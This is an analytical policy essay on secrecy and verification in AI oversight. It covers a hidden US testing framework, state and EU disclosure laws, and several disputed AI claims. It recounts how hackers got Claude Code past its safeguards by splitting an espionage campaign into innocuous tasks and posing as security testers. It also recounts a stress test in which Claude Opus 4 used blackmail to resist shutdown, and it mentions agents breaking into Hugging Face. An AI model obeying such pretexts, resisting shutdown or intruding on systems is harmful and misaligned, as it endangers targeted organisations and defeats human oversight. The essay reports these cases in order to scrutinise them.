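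The administration's supporters have defended withholding the framework on national security grounds and because the document will keep changing. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports the White House's argument that some of the tests may contain classified information. A columnist at Semafor thought the critics' concern was misplaced because the government had little worth hiding yet. In his view, the framework mainly lets officials learn early what new models can do, and knowledge of the models' hacking abilities is worth keeping private anyway.

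The benchmark is the easiest part of the framework to justify keeping secret. Suppose it consists of 100 hacking tasks, and the framework covers any model that completes 60. If the government published the tasks, developers could train models on them and spoil the test, and attackers would get 100 worked problems. Publishing only the number 60 would do less harm, though a foreign government might learn how much hacking ability worries the NSA. But an attacker gains nothing from knowing that a company has to log who opens the model, which officials decide, or how long they have.

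Most critics accept this distinction. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, said there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". In a letter to Trump on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, agreed that the government might have to withhold some portions, but asked it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Protect Democracy has told the court that it doesn't want the classified benchmark or the thresholds.

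The case for keeping the procedure secret is weak. The government could publish dated versions of the document as it changes. Whether to publish the list of trusted partners is a harder question, because hackers would learn from it which organisations have a model that is good at breaking into systems. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners carries no such risk. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a company got early access because it runs a power grid or because it has friends in the administration. Protect Democracy raises the possibility of favouritism in its complaint.

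### How a hidden standard affects companies, scientists and courts

A hypothetical start-up plans to release a closed model in October, and the model turns out to be good at finding software flaws. The founders weren't at the August briefing and can't tell whether the model is covered. They may lose a month for nothing if they ask for a review, but they risk an order like the one Anthropic received if they don't. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry concern that firms left out of the briefings may not volunteer because they know too little. The secrecy could therefore reduce the number of models the government gets to test.

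Large companies know more about the framework, but cooperation doesn't guarantee them a smooth release. Anthropic says the US government was among those who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet the government still issued the export order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing, but a company that has watched a rival lose two models in 90 minutes may not feel free to refuse to cooperate.

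Scientists can't check whether the tests measure what they are meant to. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report within about six weeks, and METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy points out in its complaint that outside evaluators don't know whether the government tests for this kind of failure, so they may duplicate or contradict its work. They also can't tell the government about flaws in tests they have never seen.

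According to the complaint, courts "cannot review action they cannot identify". By its own terms, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that objects to the NSA's decision about its model would have to rely on some other law. Without the framework's text, the company's lawyers can't easily argue that officials broke their own rules.

### What CAISI published and what Britain still publishes

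CAISI's record before June shows that an agency can test AI models for national security and still publish some of its results. In November 2024, under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it published a joint report with UK AISI on pre-release tests of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In September 2025 it published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. Because DeepSeek's weights are public, outsiders could try to repeat parts of the comparison. CAISI's reports did not cover everything it tested, and some of the models in its 40 evaluations were still unreleased in May.

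UK AISI has continued to publish. Its evaluation of Mythos Preview gave success rates, numbers of attempts and the limits of the tests, even though the model's hacking abilities had alarmed governments. The public version leaves out what outsiders would need to reproduce the results, but readers can still judge how much the results prove.

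## What California, New York, Illinois and the EU let companies tell officials only

The federal framework is voluntary, and outsiders can't read it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have published rules on what an AI company must make public, what it may redact and what it must report to officials but can keep from the public.

### The rules

California acted first, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Most of its requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. With each new model, the company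 must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

The company may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted originals for five years.

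Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The office may show the internal-use reports only to staff with a specific need to know, and must protect them from unauthorised access. The public can't obtain either kind of report under the state's records law.

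New York's rules are now nearly the same as California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which lawmakers amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repeats California's grounds for redaction, but companies report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and have only 72 hours to report an incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also copies most of California's rules. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It takes effect in 2027, but the duty to publish a framework and the yearly independent audits begin in 2028.

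Officials get much more information in the EU. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. A company that follows the code gives its unredacted safety framework to the European AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees these models, within five business days of approving it. By the time a model goes on the market, the company also submits a detailed Model Report, which it may redact only if national security law requires it.

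In the EU, companies publish only summaries of the framework and the Model Report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta and the main Chinese developers had not signed as of January 2026. Developers that have not signed must still obey the AI Act.

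### One risk assessment with three sensitive paragraphs

Suppose the company with the chatbot filter writes a risk assessment of a new model before releasing it. The first sensitive paragraph quotes the ten dangerous requests that got past the filter. The second explains how the company trained the model. In the third, the company admits that staff ran out of time and skipped a test it had promised in its framework. The company may lawfully remove the first paragraph to protect public safety and the second to protect trade secrets, but neither ground covers the third, which is only embarrassing.

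In California, the company only has to publish a summary of the assessment. The summary could leave out all three paragraphs, and nothing in SB 53 clearly treats such an omission as a redaction, so the duties to explain a redaction and keep the original may never apply. If the company published the whole assessment with the three paragraphs blacked out, it would have to explain each redaction.

State officials have no right to the full text either. If the company also used the model internally, they would get a second summary, again written by the company. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the Act's civil penalties. She could presumably demand the document in a lawsuit, but she would first need a reason to suspect a violation. An employee could give her one, and SB 53 forbids companies to punish staff who work on critical safety incidents for telling her about a violation or a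 specific and substantial danger. Illinois has a similar rule, but New York's amended act has none.

New York officials would receive the same summaries as California officials, although the first version of the RAISE Act would have given them more. That version, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, let state officials request a company's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. It also made companies record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. Its stated effective date was 19 March 2026, and the governor signed the amendment that replaced it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

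Starting in 2028, an auditor in Illinois would probably read all three paragraphs, because the auditor is allowed to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit. The skipped test would probably count as a material deviation from the company's framework, which the auditor would have to describe and explain in a report. The company must publish that report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact the report on the usual grounds, but not to avoid embarrassment, so the public might learn about the third paragraph.

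In the EU, the AI Office would read the full text if the assessment were part of the Model Report. The public summary could omit the first two paragraphs, and the code doesn't require the company to mark or justify the omissions.

| Regime | What the public gets | What officials get | Outsiders entitled to the full text | Must the company explain redactions? | Originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
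| California, since January 2026 | Framework and summary of the assessment | Summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports | None | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Five years |
| New York, from January 2027 | Same | Same | None | Same | Five years |
| Illinois, from 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Same, plus the redacted audit report | The auditor | Same | Five years; audit report for as long as the model is in use plus five years |
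| EU code, for companies that sign | Summaries, where necessary | Full framework and Model Report, incident reports | The AI Office | No | Records of tests and safeguards for ten years |

### The first year of SB 53

The law has so far given the public little new evidence about AI risks. California's first official report on safety incidents is not due until January 2027 and will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. The attorney general's first report on whistleblowers is due at the same time, under similar limits.

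In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify what the companies claim. According to the report, California still has to make good choices on several basic questions, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. This suggests that verification is still at an early stage.

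The writing group credits SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws and calls it a critical first step. But it writes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that officials get enough information about serious incidents. One member has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another Anthropic.

Officials may hear too little because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but as far as is known nobody was injured, so the break-in would count only if it met the fourth. That category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer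 judges this first, and if it files no report, officials may not know about the incident.

### Why vague promises are hard to check

Even an official who reads everything can only check a company's conduct against a definite standard. Suppose the company with the filter promises "appropriate safeguards before any release" in its framework. The official learns that ten of 1,000 dangerous requests got through and that the company did no tests in German. She may think this inadequate, but she can't easily show that the company broke its promise, because the framework doesn't define "appropriate".

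A rival promises not to release a model if more than five dangerous requests in 1,000 get through, and to test it in five languages. With the same evidence, the official can show in minutes that the rival broke both promises. All three states can fine a company that doesn't follow its own framework, so the rival risks a penalty because it was precise. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, though the incentive may be weak, since the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered. New York's original maximum was $10 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

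The states tell companies which topics to cover but set no safety standard. California and Illinois require a company to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, such as its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which lets officials insist on a little more. The bans on false or misleading statements do little against vague promises, which are seldom false.

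The EU code is more demanding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it requires companies to define measurable tiers of risk, with safety margins, and to include at least one tier that their models have not yet reached. But it also uses "appropriate" often, and defines the word as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", which leaves much open to dispute. METR had a similar problem with Anthropic's staff survey, because the lowest answer covered every probability below 50% and confidential access couldn't make the answers more precise.

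### Who checks what the companies send

Checking the submissions is probably harder for the states than reading them. If ten companies each sent California a summary every three months, the Office of Emergency Services would receive 40 a year, which a few specialists could read. To find out whether a summary was accurate, they would need the underlying tests and preferably the model, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly give the office a right to either.

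The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering the states' laws, and that money could pay for technical staff. California's act includes no such charge.

The AI Office gets much better material. A Model Report must explain how the company ran and scored its tests, and include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If ten of the filter's 1,000 requests got through, a random sample of five would include at least one of them only about 5% of the time. An official would need about 260 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. But the code lets the AI Office ask for a larger sample, and requires companies to include any examples that materially affect the understanding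 of a risk.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to demand access to models. Its staff could therefore write 500 new requests of their own, as the official in the first section did. That would take enough skilled people, and the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned in July 2025 that the AI Office had too few. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they backed a proposal for 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit and 200 for the AI Act as a whole. They cited UK AISI as a model for recruitment because it pays technical staff well above normal government rates and approaches candidates directly.

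The number of companies covered matters too. The drafters had assumed that five to 15 would fall under the strictest rules, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk within a few years. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Under the EU code, a test can count as reproducible even if no independent scientist can rerun it. A company can show reproducibility by securely releasing enough test data, code and documentation to the AI Office. This could be a sensible compromise for a test full of dangerous requests, but only if officials rerun it, which the EU code doesn't require.

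### What Illinois's audits will add

Illinois partly addresses the staffing problem by requiring outside audits. Each year from 2028, every large developer must hire an auditor with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. The developer pays the auditor, but payment may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Unlike an evaluator working under contract, the auditor doesn't depend on the company's goodwill to get a report published.

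An auditor who sees the original can also judge whether a redaction was necessary, which readers of the redacted document can't do. This falls within the audit because the redaction rules are in the section of the Act that the audit covers. If the company had blacked out the skipped test as a trade secret, the auditor could report that it wasn't one. An official in California who suspected the same thing would have no explicit right to see the original.

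But the audit covers compliance with the law, not whether a model is safe. If the framework promises only "appropriate safeguards", the auditor will have the same difficulty as the official. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but specialists have not yet agreed on how to audit many claims about AI safety. Brundage and colleagues judged the two highest of their four levels of assurance not yet feasible, so the first Illinois audits probably could not rule out determined deception.

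The rules on independence let the company choose its auditor, and a firm that hopes to keep the contract has a reason to please the company. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether the term would cover METR, which takes no money from AI companies but uses a lot of their computing power for free. It would more plausibly cover Faculty, whose owner promotes Anthropic's products.

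The company may also make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. This protects secrets, but an auditor who can't keep notes may struggle to defend a disputed finding months later. State officials can't easily settle such a dispute, because they receive the redacted report. They may ask for access to the report, but the Act allows redactions there too. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports in officials' possession from the public records law, but it doesn't require a company to hand one over.

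Illinois could accept a federal law in place of these rules only if that law required equivalent independent audits. Judging by what outsiders know of its terms, the voluntary federal testing programme would not qualify.

### How much should stay confidential

Martinez argues in the American University Business Law Review that SB 53 puts companies in a difficult position, because they often license other firms' technology under non-disclosure agreements but may redact only the documents they publish, not those they send to the state. The objection has some merit, but under SB 53 companies mostly send the state summaries, which they can write without revealing a partner's secrets. The objection is stronger in the EU, where companies must send unredacted reports.

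The California Legislature gave a different reason for keeping reports to officials from the public. It found that they might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. A report on an unrepaired flaw is one example. Companies may also report sooner and more frankly if competitors can't read the reports. The safety reason weakens with time, because a flaw that attackers could exploit in March may be harmless by December, but none of the three state laws sets a date on which an incident report becomes public.

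The main argument for publishing more rests on the laws' own logic. Akerman compares the Illinois act to US securities law, which requires sellers to disclose enough for buyers to judge an investment, rather than judging it for them. Summaries with unmarked gaps are a poor basis for that judgement. Customers would learn little from an annual report that describes incidents without naming the companies involved, because they couldn't tell whether their own supplier had a problem.

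Companies could publish much more without helping an attacker. The company with the filter could say how many dangerous requests it tested, how many got through and which promised tests it skipped, while withholding the ten requests and its training method. Legislators could also require it to mark omissions from a summary the same way as redactions.

New York may be able to add to companies' duties without a new law. Its office can consider additional reporting and publication duties if it finds that they would improve safety and transparency, and the act gives the example of having companies send their frameworks to the office. The office could therefore try to restore some of what the March 2026 amendment removed, perhaps including the duty to record tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them.

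## Three widely cited AI claims that outsiders could not check

The reporting laws cover what AI companies must send to officials, but many claims about AI reach lawmakers through newspapers, preprints and company announcements, and nobody has to supply the evidence for these. Three such claims that spread widely in 2024 and 2025 were that an AI tool had greatly sped up discovery at a company's laboratories, that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate most of a spying campaign, and that AI was behind 80% of ransomware attacks. In each case, readers lacked something they needed to check the claim.

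### A 44% rise in new materials

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a preprint called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* about an unnamed US company with more than 1,000 researchers. Teams there that used an AI tool had supposedly produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and generated 17% more product innovations than teams without it, according to The Decoder.

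Readers could judge whether the method suited the question, but they couldn't ask the company whether the study had happened, because they didn't know which company it was. Keita and Homan showed with their two invented tables that plausible numbers don't prove anyone ran an experiment.

The Wall Street Journal, *Nature* and The Atlantic all covered the paper's findings, Futurism reports. Two of MIT's best-known economists, David Autor and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, praised the paper, and MIT promoted it. Gizmodo's *MIT Backs Away From Paper Claiming Scientists Make More Discoveries with AI* recalls that the paper had "floored" professors in the field. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, referenced it, though this doesn't show that either based any advice on it.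 But no journal had accepted the paper, which the Quarterly Journal of Economics was still considering.

A computer scientist outside MIT then raised concerns, according to Digital Watch's *Integrity concerns prompt MIT to reject AI innovation study*. Acemoglu and Autor took their own doubts to the university, which began a confidential review in early February 2025. On 16 May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT had told Toner-Rodgers, who had left by then, to request the paper's withdrawal from the preprint site. He had not done so, and MIT asked the site to mark it as withdrawn. Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking publicly because the paper was affecting projections about AI and science even though no journal had published it.

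MIT's correction also came from a confidential review with a public verdict. Student privacy law and MIT's own policy prevented it from disclosing the outcome, so outsiders still don't know exactly what was wrong with the data. The verdict is still easy to believe, because MIT and the two professors embarrassed themselves by disowning work they had praised. The paper is no longer evidence that AI speeds up research, though AI may well do so.

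### Claude and the espionage campaign

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them, with Claude doing 80–90% of the tactical work.

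The hackers had built a program that broke each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and handed them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each job looked harmless by itself, and the hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw, write an exploit and use it to get in. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in.

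Anthropic named none of the targets and published no prompts, logs or indicators of compromise. These indicators are traces of an attack, such as the hackers' tools or the addresses of their computers. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that an organisation can infer that the same group attacked it if it finds the same traces on its own network. Without indicators from Anthropic, defenders couldn't tell whether GTG-1002 had attacked them too. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners had recently published detailed indicators for other Chinese state-sponsored spying.

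Security researchers complained at once. British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," as quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. A consultant quoted by The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but pointed out that outsiders didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often humans had stepped in or how reliable Claude's output was.

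Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. He said of the indicators, "it's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public". Anthropic also notified the authorities, and affected organisations "where appropriate". A better reason for secrecy would be that hackers could learn from a published list which of their servers investigators have found, and replace them. But CISA and its partners accepted that risk when they published their own indicators.

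Indicators would help to confirm that the break-ins happened, but outsiders would need the logs to check how much of the work Claude did. The indicators also might not show who was behind the break-ins. Klein said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of known Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. The working hours are weak evidence, because several other countries share China's time zone and a careful impostor could keep the same hours. The overlapping infrastructure is much stronger evidence, but Anthropic kept the details private.

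Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop it was odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model when they could have used a private one. She suspected they wanted people to notice. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, according to a Japanese website that records controversies involving technology companies.

The figure of 80–90% depends on what counts as work. People built the program that ran the attacks, which Klein said was the hardest part. Suppose they spent 200 hours building it, and the attacks then took 100 hours, of which Claude did 90. Claude would have done 90% of the attack work but only 30% of the whole. Claude also invented credentials and exaggerated its findings, so operators had to check all its claimed results.

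The automation is plausible. Researchers at New York University had already used ChatGPT in a similar system to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, and AI models have since become much better at hacking, as UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview showed. But this doesn't confirm the percentage or who was responsible. Soon after the announcement, SC Media noted that no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated the attribution, and none appears to have done so by early December 2026. The threat catalogue MITRE ATT&CK attributes the campaign more cautiously than Anthropic did, to a "likely China nexus" group. MITRE compiles its catalogue from published reporting, so the entry does not come from a separate investigation.

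### How Congress used the espionage report

Two weeks after the announcement, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. The committee wrote in its letter that the incident "demonstrates" what state-sponsored hackers can now do with American AI. Eleven of the letter's twelve footnotes cite Anthropic's own report, and the other cites a Wall Street Journal article about the same campaign. In its press release, the committee used the more cautious phrase "partially autonomous".

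Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, appeared at the hearing on 17 December, which is recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, called the campaign "the first-ever AI-powered cyber attack against our country" that anyone knew of. Andy Ogles, the Republican chairing the hearing, called it "an intentional attack to undermine the United States of America".

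Graham's written testimony doesn't support this description. He said that the hackers had targeted about 30 systems belonging to "foreign governments and global companies". Some of the companies may have been American, but he didn't say that the United States was the main target. Lee nevertheless wrote of "approximately 30 US targets" in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, a post for the security training organisation SANS. CyberScoop made a different mistake in reporting that the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, although Anthropic had reported only a handful of successful breaches.

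No member asked what outsiders could check. Dale Strong, a Republican, came closest when he asked what visibility the Department of Homeland Security and CISA have into such incidents, and Graham replied that he wasn't familiar with the specifics. Josh Brecheen, another Republican, asked which part of the department had worked with Anthropic so that he could thank it, and Graham offered to follow up. The hearing therefore did not establish which authorities had received the evidence or whether they agreed with Anthropic's conclusions.

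President Trump had recently agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China, and Magaziner cited the campaign as a reason not to. Graham also argued for keeping such chips from China, for more government testing of models, and for better ways to share information about threats. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the chip question because it competes with Chinese developers.

### The 80% ransomware figure

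Ransomware is malicious software that typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of the four authors belonged to a cybersecurity research group at MIT's Sloan business school. The other two worked for Safe Security, a security vendor that had something to gain from alarming companies about AI.

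In their working paper, they counted 2,811 attacks and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to criminal groups that they described as AI-enabled. The totals for the eight groups they list add up to 2,272, so they had counted every attack by those groups, whether or not AI was involved. By this method, if a gang had once used a chatbot to edit an email, all its attacks would count as AI-driven.

Even correct labels for all eight groups would not show that AI drove 80% of attacks. The result also depended heavily on a few labels. The LockBit group alone accounted for 815 attacks, and without it the share would fall to 52%.

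The evidence for the labels was thin. For four of the groups, which carried out 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, the authors cited CISA advisories. Gooding (2025), writing for the software security company Socket, pointed out that none of those advisories mentions AI. For Akira, with 314 attacks, they cited a web page whose title predicts AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period they were studying. The title of their source for Funksec does describe AI-powered ransomware, but that group carried out only 74 attacks.

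The claim became stronger as others repeated it. The body of the paper covered attacks by groups that use AI, but the subtitle already called the attacks "AI-Driven". MIT Sloan then published a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. In September, Sivesind (2025) told security professionals in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic rested on comprehensive, real-world data.

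In late October, Beaumont and other security researchers criticized the paper. Techzine reports that specialists couldn't tell how AI involvement had been determined, and that Beaumont thought the work resembled marketing more than science. MIT Sloan removed the paper and gave its blog post a more neutral title. No hearing record, official letter or government report is known to have relied on the figure.

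Critics could find these problems without confidential access because the table and footnotes were public. But the paper had been online for about six months before the criticism led MIT Sloan to remove it.

### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic published the method of another much-discussed 2025 experiment in detail, but people still misread it in public debate. That May, its researchers gave several AI models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that he planned to shut the AI model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. All the models tested tried to obstruct his plans in some way, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*.

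The researchers got this result by repeatedly closing off alternatives until the harmful choice looked like the best way for the model to achieve its aim. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that if a model tried to email the chief executive instead, the team added a line to its instructions saying that he was on a plane and out of reach. Lynch stressed that the model could always have accepted being replaced.

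Most news coverage left this out and ran under headlines such as "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Transformer reports that the finding was also mentioned in Congress but does not name the hearing.

In July 2025 researchers at UK AISI wrote that many experiments of this kind relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses or control conditions. They compared these experiments with studies from the 1970s in which excited researchers thought that chimpanzees had learned sign language. They also wrote that their criticisms did not apply to every paper, and that they wanted better methods because they took the risks seriously. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, misread the criticism as showing that the tests were "effectively designed to grab headlines".

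The Anthropic researchers bear some responsibility for the headlines, since Lynch said they had wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible". Evan Hubinger, another researcher on the study, replied that Anthropic had always made clear that this was a stress test and not normal use.

Because the method was open, critics could object to particular choices, such as the line about the plane. A second team could delete that line and count how often the models still turned to blackmail. José Orallo, an AI researcher at Cambridge, thinks the right question is how likely the behaviour is and what makes it more likely, and this test would begin to answer it. Nobody outside Anthropic and its partners can test the account of GTG-1002 in the same way.

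### False, unconfirmed and overstated claims

These claims have different problems, so dismissing them all as hype would be a mistake. Even statements about the same event can differ in how well the evidence supports them.

| Statement | Standing in December 2026 | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI tool raised discovery of new materials by 44% at a US company | MIT has disowned the only evidence | The company's name and records |
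| AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks | The authors' own count doesn't support it, and the true share is unknown | Evidence of AI use in individual attacks |
| GTG-1002 broke into about 30 organisations | False, by Anthropic's own account | Already settled |
| GTG-1002 worked for the Chinese state | Unconfirmed in public | The infrastructure evidence, or a government's published assessment |
| Claude did 80–90% of the work | Unconfirmed, and unclear | Logs, and a definition of "work" |
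| AI models blackmail people who try to shut them down | True in a contrived test, overstated as a general prediction | Rates in more ordinary situations |

An unconfirmed claim may well be true. Anthropic had the logs, and its announcement was partly embarrassing because hackers had got past Claude's safeguards. But the announcement also advertised Claude's abilities, so the company's motives don't settle whether the claim is true. The firms that received the indicators could probably tell if the indicators were wrong, though their agreements with Anthropic might prevent them from saying so.

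### When governments cannot wait for proof

Officials can reasonably reply that they can't wait for outsiders to confirm everything. Governments routinely act on intelligence that they can't publish without exposing its source, and the US government restricted two Claude models in June 2026 without publishing its evidence. If Anthropic had waited for independent confirmation before warning the targets of GTG-1002, the hackers would have had more time to steal data. Warnings and account bans are also fairly easy to reverse. A mistaken export ban can do much more damage than a mistaken warning, which may take up a few days of a security team's time.

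This reply justifies acting on evidence that officials have seen but can't release. It is much less convincing if they have seen only public evidence. The House committee may have had private briefings, but its letter cites none. Congress can hold closed hearings, so the committee could have asked Anthropic for the indicators and some of the logs without making them public.

How much confirmation officials need also depends on how much their argument relies on the claim. Shri Thanedar, the senior Democrat on one of the two subcommittees, opposed the chip sales partly because the Justice Department had warned that China would use AI chips to modernise its military. Graham's main worry was that Chinese companies with enough chips could train models that match or surpass American ones at hacking. Both arguments would hold even if Claude had done only 40% of the work for GTG-1002. Magaziner's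 argument depended much more on the details, because he presented the campaign as an attack on the United States.

Economists could have waited for the journal's decision or warned readers that nobody had verified the data. No emergency forced anyone to forecast AI's effect on science in early 2025, so the need for speed doesn't excuse their reliance on the preprint.

Ransomware is an urgent problem, and a wrong explanation of it can misdirect the response. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who also testified at the December hearing, cited figures from the telecoms company Verizon. Organisations had fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the outside world, with a median repair time of 32 days. Attackers can begin mass exploitation of flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities within a median of five days. A hospital that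 spent its security budget on defences against AI because of the 80% figure might leave such flaws open, and ransomware gangs can exploit them without AI.

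## Proposed rules for safety claims whose evidence cannot be published

Officials and journalists relied on the claims in the previous section without being able to check them, and two audits from 2026 suggest that this is usual. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, ICML 2026) examines 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Chaudhury scored each claim on a six-field rubric to find out whether a reader could validate it using only what the developer had released with it. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable.

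The main causes were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of how the developer ran the test, and lack of access to the test setting. The chatbot-filter company could fail in all three ways. "Blocks 99% of dangerous requests" is ambiguous if the company doesn't say which requests count as dangerous. The description of the test is incomplete if it leaves out the rule for counting refusals. Nobody can rerun the test without the 1,000 prompts. Only the prompts would be much use to an attacker, and the company could fix the other two problems by adding a paragraph. Much of the gap may therefore have little to do with secrecy.

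Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and 61 claims is a small sample. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, used a three-point scale to rate 412 claims from 68 Hugging Face model cards (the descriptions developers publish with their models) and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project. Mahule found 38.1% well supported. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The two audits used different scales, so their percentages aren't comparable, but most claims in both fell short.

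### Which claims the Oxford proposal covers

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues, four computer scientists at Oxford, proposed that NeurIPS set special rules for papers that make safety claims about the most advanced models. They argue that the most consequential claims are often the hardest to reproduce. Anyone can rerun a standard image-recognition test, but when outside experts test a model and find no dangerous help with weapons, the published result is usually a few sentences of prose.

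The rules would apply to claims that a model is safe enough, but not to scores alone. "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" is a result, and the rules would cover it only if the paper uses it in its abstract, conclusion or policy advice to argue that the model is ready for release or that its safeguards suffice.

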